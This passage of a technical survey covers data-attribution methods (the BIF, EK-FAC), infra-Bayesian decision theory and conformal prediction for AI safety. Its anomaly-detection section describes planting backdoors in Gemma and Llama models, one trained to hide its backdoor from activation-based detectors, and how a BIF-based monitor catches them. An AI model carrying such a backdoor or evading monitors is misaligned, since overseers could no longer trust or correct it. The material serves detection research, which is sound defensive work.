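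Several recent evaluations of attribution methods leave out the BIF. Vary and colleagues tested four other methods. *Under the Influence* trained language models with and without the data for a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, and tested three approximations to classical influence. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts so that the researchers knew which documents had taught each fact. EK-FAC's recall of those documents fell from 0.70 to 0.45 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. One cause was the usual loss, which multiplies the gradient of a token predicted with probability p by 1 − p, leaving almost no gradient for the tokens the model has learned best. Kreer and colleagues sometimes divide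 the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which turns it into a correlation. For single tokens, this cancels the factor 1 − p to first order, so the BIF might do well on this benchmark, but it is not among the methods Yu and colleagues list.

EK-FAC may also be a weak baseline to match. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples most affected whether four language models declined unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples worked much better than rewriting the answers in random examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of reweighting, which is what influence functions estimate.

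### Sampler settings as part of the definition

Changing β or γ changes the distribution, and therefore the quantity that a perfect sampler would return, whereas an inaccurate matrix inverse is an error in computing a fixed quantity. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that these settings are part of the definition and that there is no rigorous way to choose them. The table shows the values they used and those from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which estimates related covariances to remove biases from reward models.

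| Experiment | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, influence between tokens | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Pythia models, speed comparison | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M, retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| Inception-v1 on ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model (*Patterning in Practice*) | 300 | 50,000 | 167 |

With 47,500 images, an nβ of 200 means a temperature of about 240, as if the network had seen only 200 images. The last column gives the equivalent damping constant, calculated with the approximation above. It is 50 for the CIFAR-10 test, where EK-FAC used a damping of 10⁻⁸.

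These differences can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose the first affects the test loss through a direction with curvature 100 and the second through a direction with curvature 1, and the products of their gradients with the test gradient are 20 and 1. With damping d, their scores have sizes 20/(100 + d) and 1/(1 + d). At d = 3.5 the second example ranks higher, with 0.222 against 0.193. At d = 50 the first ranks higher, with 0.133 against 0.020.

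The results are more reassuring on CIFAR-10, where Kreer and colleagues varied nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000. After they discarded the first 100 steps of each chain, the LDS was stable wherever the recorded loss had levelled off. On Pythia-14M, the LDS depended heavily on the settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* found that learning coefficients estimated with the same kind of sampler also changed steadily with γ, and advises holding the settings constant when comparing estimates.

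Without retraining results to tune against, researchers mostly judge the sampler's settings by eye. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual check for a related covariance, plotting the loss against the sampling step to see whether it rises and then fluctuates around a stable level. This can reveal a diverging sampler, but not which of two stable settings gives scores closer to the effects of retraining.

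Plausible examples are weak evidence too. For a photograph of a terrier, both the BIF and EK-FAC rank other terriers among the most influential training images. But *The Loss Kernel* (2025), which studies the same covariances, recovered the labels of its inputs perfectly after ten sampling steps on an untrained model, because noise in the output layer made the losses of inputs with the same label rise and fall together.

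The BIF and EK-FAC can give the same influence opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different scales, since oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. On this view, β and γ control the scale. A developer deciding whether to delete the orange images would still need to know which scale matches the effect of retraining without them.

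### Detecting anomalous behaviour

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use the BIF to detect when a model produces an output by unusual means. They test this on a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. They take a small set of trusted inputs, sample weights near those of the trained network, and record how the loss on each input varies across the samples. For a new input, they use the loss on the model's own answer, so they don't need the correct one. If this loss correlates strongly with the losses on the trusted inputs, the model is probably processing the new input normally. A low correlation suggests an anomaly.

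Keenan and colleagues' best method for checking inputs one at a time had an average defence score of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence, on 25 combinations of image data sets and backdoor attacks with 5% of the training data poisoned. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards blocking attacks without losing accuracy on clean inputs. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their method led by only 0.63 to 0.59. They chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which someone who did not know the attack could not do. They also got the 0.93 with the best of three ways of combining correlations, and a plain average scored 0.89.

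Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often a triggered input looked more anomalous than a clean one. This measure does not depend on a threshold. The rate was at least 98% in every test. It was 100% for a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine internal activations, while the best of those detectors reached 91%.

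Their explanation is that a backdoor must preserve the model's normal performance, so it has to use directions in weight space that barely affect that performance. They support this with a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. Capturing 90% of the squared gradient took the 208 most curved directions for clean inputs and the 1,605 most curved for backdoored inputs. Their derivation uses a Laplace approximation, which they say is "not strictly valid" for networks and offer only as geometric intuition.

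Detection requires less of the BIF than attribution does. The score only has to separate two groups of inputs, and researchers can test this directly with known backdoors, without retraining the model. Keenan and colleagues found that performance was stable over a wide range of sampler settings. The method takes more compute than a detector that needs a single forward pass, so they suggest using it to check inputs that a less compute-intensive monitor has already flagged. It also requires inputs that the model is known to process normally, which are harder to collect than inputs it answers correctly. Most of the tests used planted backdoors. There is preliminary evidence that the method also detects adversarial images and images unlike the training data, but Keenan and colleagues did not test it on models that had learned to deceive in ordinary training.

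## Infra-Bayesianism and conformal prediction: guarantees without a correct model

When every model in a family is wrong, Bayesian inference can predict poorly, as Grünwald and van Ommen showed with linear regression. Infra-Bayesianism and conformal prediction give guarantees even when the family does not contain the process that generated the data. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of possibilities, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. Conformal prediction works with any trained model and uses its errors on held-out examples to decide how wide its predictions should be.

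### Worlds that contain the agent

Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They start from an agent that has to learn about a world it is part of. An exact hypothesis would have to describe the agent's own computation and everything around it, including other agents that may be more complex. Running such a hypothesis would take more computation than the agent has, so the hypotheses it can use never include the true one.

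Two players who are learning about each other face a similar obstacle. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it, and then at least one player is learning with a wrong model. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that does contain such a strategy, and it is still open.

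In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. For example, an agent that cannot predict a sequence of bits exactly may still learn that every other bit is 0. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions in which those bits are 0, with no constraint on the remaining bits.

### Judging a set by its worst case

Credal sets come from imprecise probability, which has a long history in philosophy and statistics (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). A credal set is a set of probability distributions that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The agent values each action at its lowest expected reward over the set and picks the action with the highest value.

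Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and it can bet one unit at even odds on either side. In the worst case for a bet on heads, the chance of heads is 0.4 and the bet's expected value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In the worst case for a bet on tails, the chance of heads is 0.7 and the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Declining has a value of 0, so an agent that judges each option by its worst case declines both bets.

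A Bayesian has to choose a single probability of heads and would accept one of the bets unless that probability was exactly one half. With a uniform prior over the interval, the probability is 0.55 and the expected gain from betting on heads is 0.1 units. The worst-case agent would bet on heads only if a win paid at least 1.5 units.

People often behave like the worst-case agent. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses the Ellsberg paradox as an example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a $100 bet on red the same as one on black, but value both bets less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because the values of the two bets on that urn would then add up to $100. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6,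 the worst-case rule values each bet at $40.

Randomising can also help a worst-case agent, although it never helps a Bayesian. If the agent in the coin example had to bet, it would do best to pick its side by flipping its own fair coin, which makes the expected value 0 whatever the chance of heads. This works only if nothing in the world can predict the agent's coin. Diffractor and Vanessa use deterministic policies partly to avoid assuming a source of randomness that the environment can never read.

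### Updating without contradicting the plan

A worst-case agent cannot simply apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

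Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up, which earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the side that came up would earn 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is lower. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately. Either answer could then earn 0, so both have the same worst case and the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

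The remedy is to record how much the possibility of tails contributed to the expected reward in each environment. This contribution is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding it back gives "heads" a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0.5, which agrees with the plan. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be one, and a constant for the value of branches that did not happen.

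The same framework can handle an environment that predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, open box as well. The agent evaluates whole policies, so it can account for how the prediction depends on its policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested a version in which the closed box could hold $10 and the open one held $1, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). When the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, their agent took only the closed box, which is the best policy at those accuracies. They gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its decision-making but not its learning.

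### What the regret bounds require

The formal results mostly concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and observes an outcome. In the infra-Bayesian version, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm, and each round an adversary may pick any distribution in the chosen arm's set. Regret is the difference between the total reward the learner could have guaranteed by knowing the right hypothesis and the total it earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

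Infra-Bayesianism weakens the correct-model assumption, but it still assumes that at least one hypothesis in the class allows whatever the environment does. It also compares the learner with a modest standard, the reward the learner could guarantee against the worst behaviour that the hypothesis allows.

Kosoy illustrates the setting with a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. A hypothesis gives the total and leaves the split open. Kosoy's algorithm keeps the hypotheses that are consistent with the data so far, and chooses the arm with the best guaranteed reward under the most optimistic of them. Its regret over N rounds grows like √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires four conditions:

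- Each credal set depends only on the average outcome.
- Linear equations define the set, not inequalities.
- The reward is convex in the outcome and does not change too abruptly.
- A fixed, finite number of parameters describes the hypotheses.

The second condition excludes some simple beliefs, such as "the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7", which is a pair of inequalities. The theorem therefore does not cover learning such an interval from wins and losses alone. Kosoy also proves that inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one family of problems with D dimensions, the regret grows at least as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). With 21 dimensions and a million rounds, this bound is about 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √N, ignoring constants.

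*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider class of problems and characterises which of them a learner can solve with regret that grows like T raised to a power below 1, where T is the number of rounds. For linear bandits, it reduces the regret bound's dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear. It also covers reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. There the regret bound grows like √(H²S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). But the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

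Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that can be solved in polynomial time with regret of about √T over T rounds. The arms and outcomes must each fill a ball, the reward must be linear, and the constraints must be linear equations whose solution sets are not too close to tangent to the outcome ball. The algorithm repeats one arm until the average outcome conflicts with its current estimate of the constraints, then updates the estimate. It makes only about log T updates. Each adds at most about λ to the regret, where λ is a setting of the algorithm, and the remaining rounds add about T/λ in total. Setting λ to √T balances the two. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a weaker T^(2/3) bound, which the language model GPT-6 Astra improved to about √T.

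Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist. One such generalisation replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This is a serious restriction, since a finite list is the most natural way to describe many decisions. Learning can remain hard even when it is easy to find the best arm for a known hypothesis.

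None of these results applies to a trained neural network. They concern algorithms that maintain explicit sets of hypotheses, and the reinforcement learning bound depends on the number of individual states. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states.

The bounds also assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In each, the first move leads permanently to either the best outcome or the worst. The right move in one environment is the wrong move in the other, so no policy can have low regret in both. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when some actions are irreversible, and many safety problems involve such actions.

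### The price of caution in a small agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and measured the benefits and drawbacks of its caution. In their main test, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives the reward more often, but leaves the probability that the world is risky unspecified.

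| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it gave up nearly all the extra reward from the better arm.

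The Bayesian agent failed because its prior was very confident and wrong. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had about a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10. A Bayesian that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid the trapped arm whenever it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. The experiment is a good argument against trusting a precise prior of 1%, but a rough prior of 10% would also have prevented most of the damage. The infra-Bayesian agent handles only finite outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and problems whose state doesn't change, and extending it to neural networks is still an open problem.

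### Coverage from exchangeability

Conformal prediction asks for much less than a good policy. It turns a model's single prediction into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

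1. Train a model on one part of the data, and keep n other examples for calibration.
2. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model badly, such as the size of the prediction error.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer for each calibration example.
4. For an error rate α, round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
5. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

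With 99 calibration scores and an error rate of 10%, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are balls drawn from an urn without replacement. Because training did not use the calibration examples or the new one, their n + 1 scores are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the score of the new example's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1).

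If no scores are tied, coverage is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), because rounding k up adds less than 1/(n + 1). With 99 scores and α = 0.1, these bounds are 90% and 91%, and coverage is exactly 90% because k needed no rounding. Ties can raise coverage but can't lower it.

This argument doesn't assume convexity, a large sample or a correct model. Suppose an analyst assumes that prediction errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 2. The analyst's 90% interval extends 1.64 either side of the prediction and contains the truth only about 59% of the time. Split conformal prediction with the same model would widen the interval to about 3.3 either side, without needing the true standard deviation. Unlike a Laplace approximation, it also doesn't depend on whether training reached a peak of the posterior. With a poor model, the prediction sets still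 have the promised coverage but may be too large to be useful.

Very low error rates need a lot of data. If k is larger than n, no calibration score can serve as the threshold, and the method has to output every possible answer. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1% takes at least 99 calibration examples, and guaranteeing a rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999.

### Robots that ask and models that withhold claims

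*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. A language model proposes several possible next actions, and the robot keeps those that pass the conformal threshold. It carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person to choose if several do. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the least confident step of each task, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan. Their method reached the chosen success rates with 10 to 24% less human help than the alternatives tested. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can physically do what it has planned.

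Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the idea to written answers. They split an answer into separate claims, score the confidence in each, and delete the claims below a threshold. To set the threshold, they have people check the claims in a set of sample answers. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim, and then use the k-th smallest of these values. On factual questions and mathematics problems, they could guarantee that 80 to 90% of answers contained no false claims while keeping most of the original text. An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee has to be judged together with how much text remains.

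In later work, *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) focus on a model's worst outputs, such as the most toxic ones, rather than its average error. They calibrate an automatic scorer against human ratings and control quantities such as the average harm among the worst few percent of outputs. This is closer to what safety requires, since a low average can hide a few very harmful outputs.

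### What the average leaves out

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. The actual coverage is fixed once a developer has drawn a calibration set. Across different sets of 99 scores, it has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which falls to 0.9 points with 999 scores. In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) argue that a guarantee about the average hides this variation, and propose a Bayesian version that gives the likely range of losses.

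Coverage can also differ between kinds of case. If nine cases in ten are easy and have 97% coverage, while the rest are hard and have 27%, the average coverage is still 90%. A robot with this pattern would fail most often in the hard cases, where it most needed to ask for help.

Calibrating each group separately fixes this if the developer can name the groups in advance and has enough examples of each. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, without further assumptions, any method that guarantees coverage for every individual input must give uselessly wide intervals when inputs are continuous. For language models, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) instead make the guarantee hold across chosen kinds of prompt in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, and lower the promised level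 for prompts where keeping it would delete too much of the answer.

### When deployment differs from calibration

Exchangeability fails when new cases come from a different source than the calibration examples. If the errors in the Gaussian example doubled in size after calibration, the 90% interval would again cover only about 59% of cases, and the output would not show the change. Optimisation can also break exchangeability, because an answer that a developer picks for its high reward score is no longer a typical draw.

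Several repairs exist, and each needs extra information. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) handles the case where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Its method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The guarantee depends on knowing how much more or less common each kind of input has become, which developers usually have to estimate.

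Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate during deployment. After each case, they set

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if not, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers αₜ and so widens the next set. Adding up these updates shows that the average of errₜ − α over T cases is (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), with the final α taken after case T. Since αₜ can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1, the average error rate approaches α for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, it is within 0.91 percentage points of the target after 10,000 cases, but the bound is ten times looser after 1,000. The method needs to learn the right answer after every case, and a long-run average is little comfort if one early miss is catastrophic.

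A developer who gets no feedback can plan for a limited amount of change, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between a calibration case and a deployment case. Coverage can then fall by at most 5 points, so calibrating for 95% guarantees at least 90%. With 99 calibration scores, the developer would use the 95th smallest instead of the 90th. This makes the prediction sets wider even if nothing changes. The developer also cannot tell from calibration data alone whether 5 points is enough.
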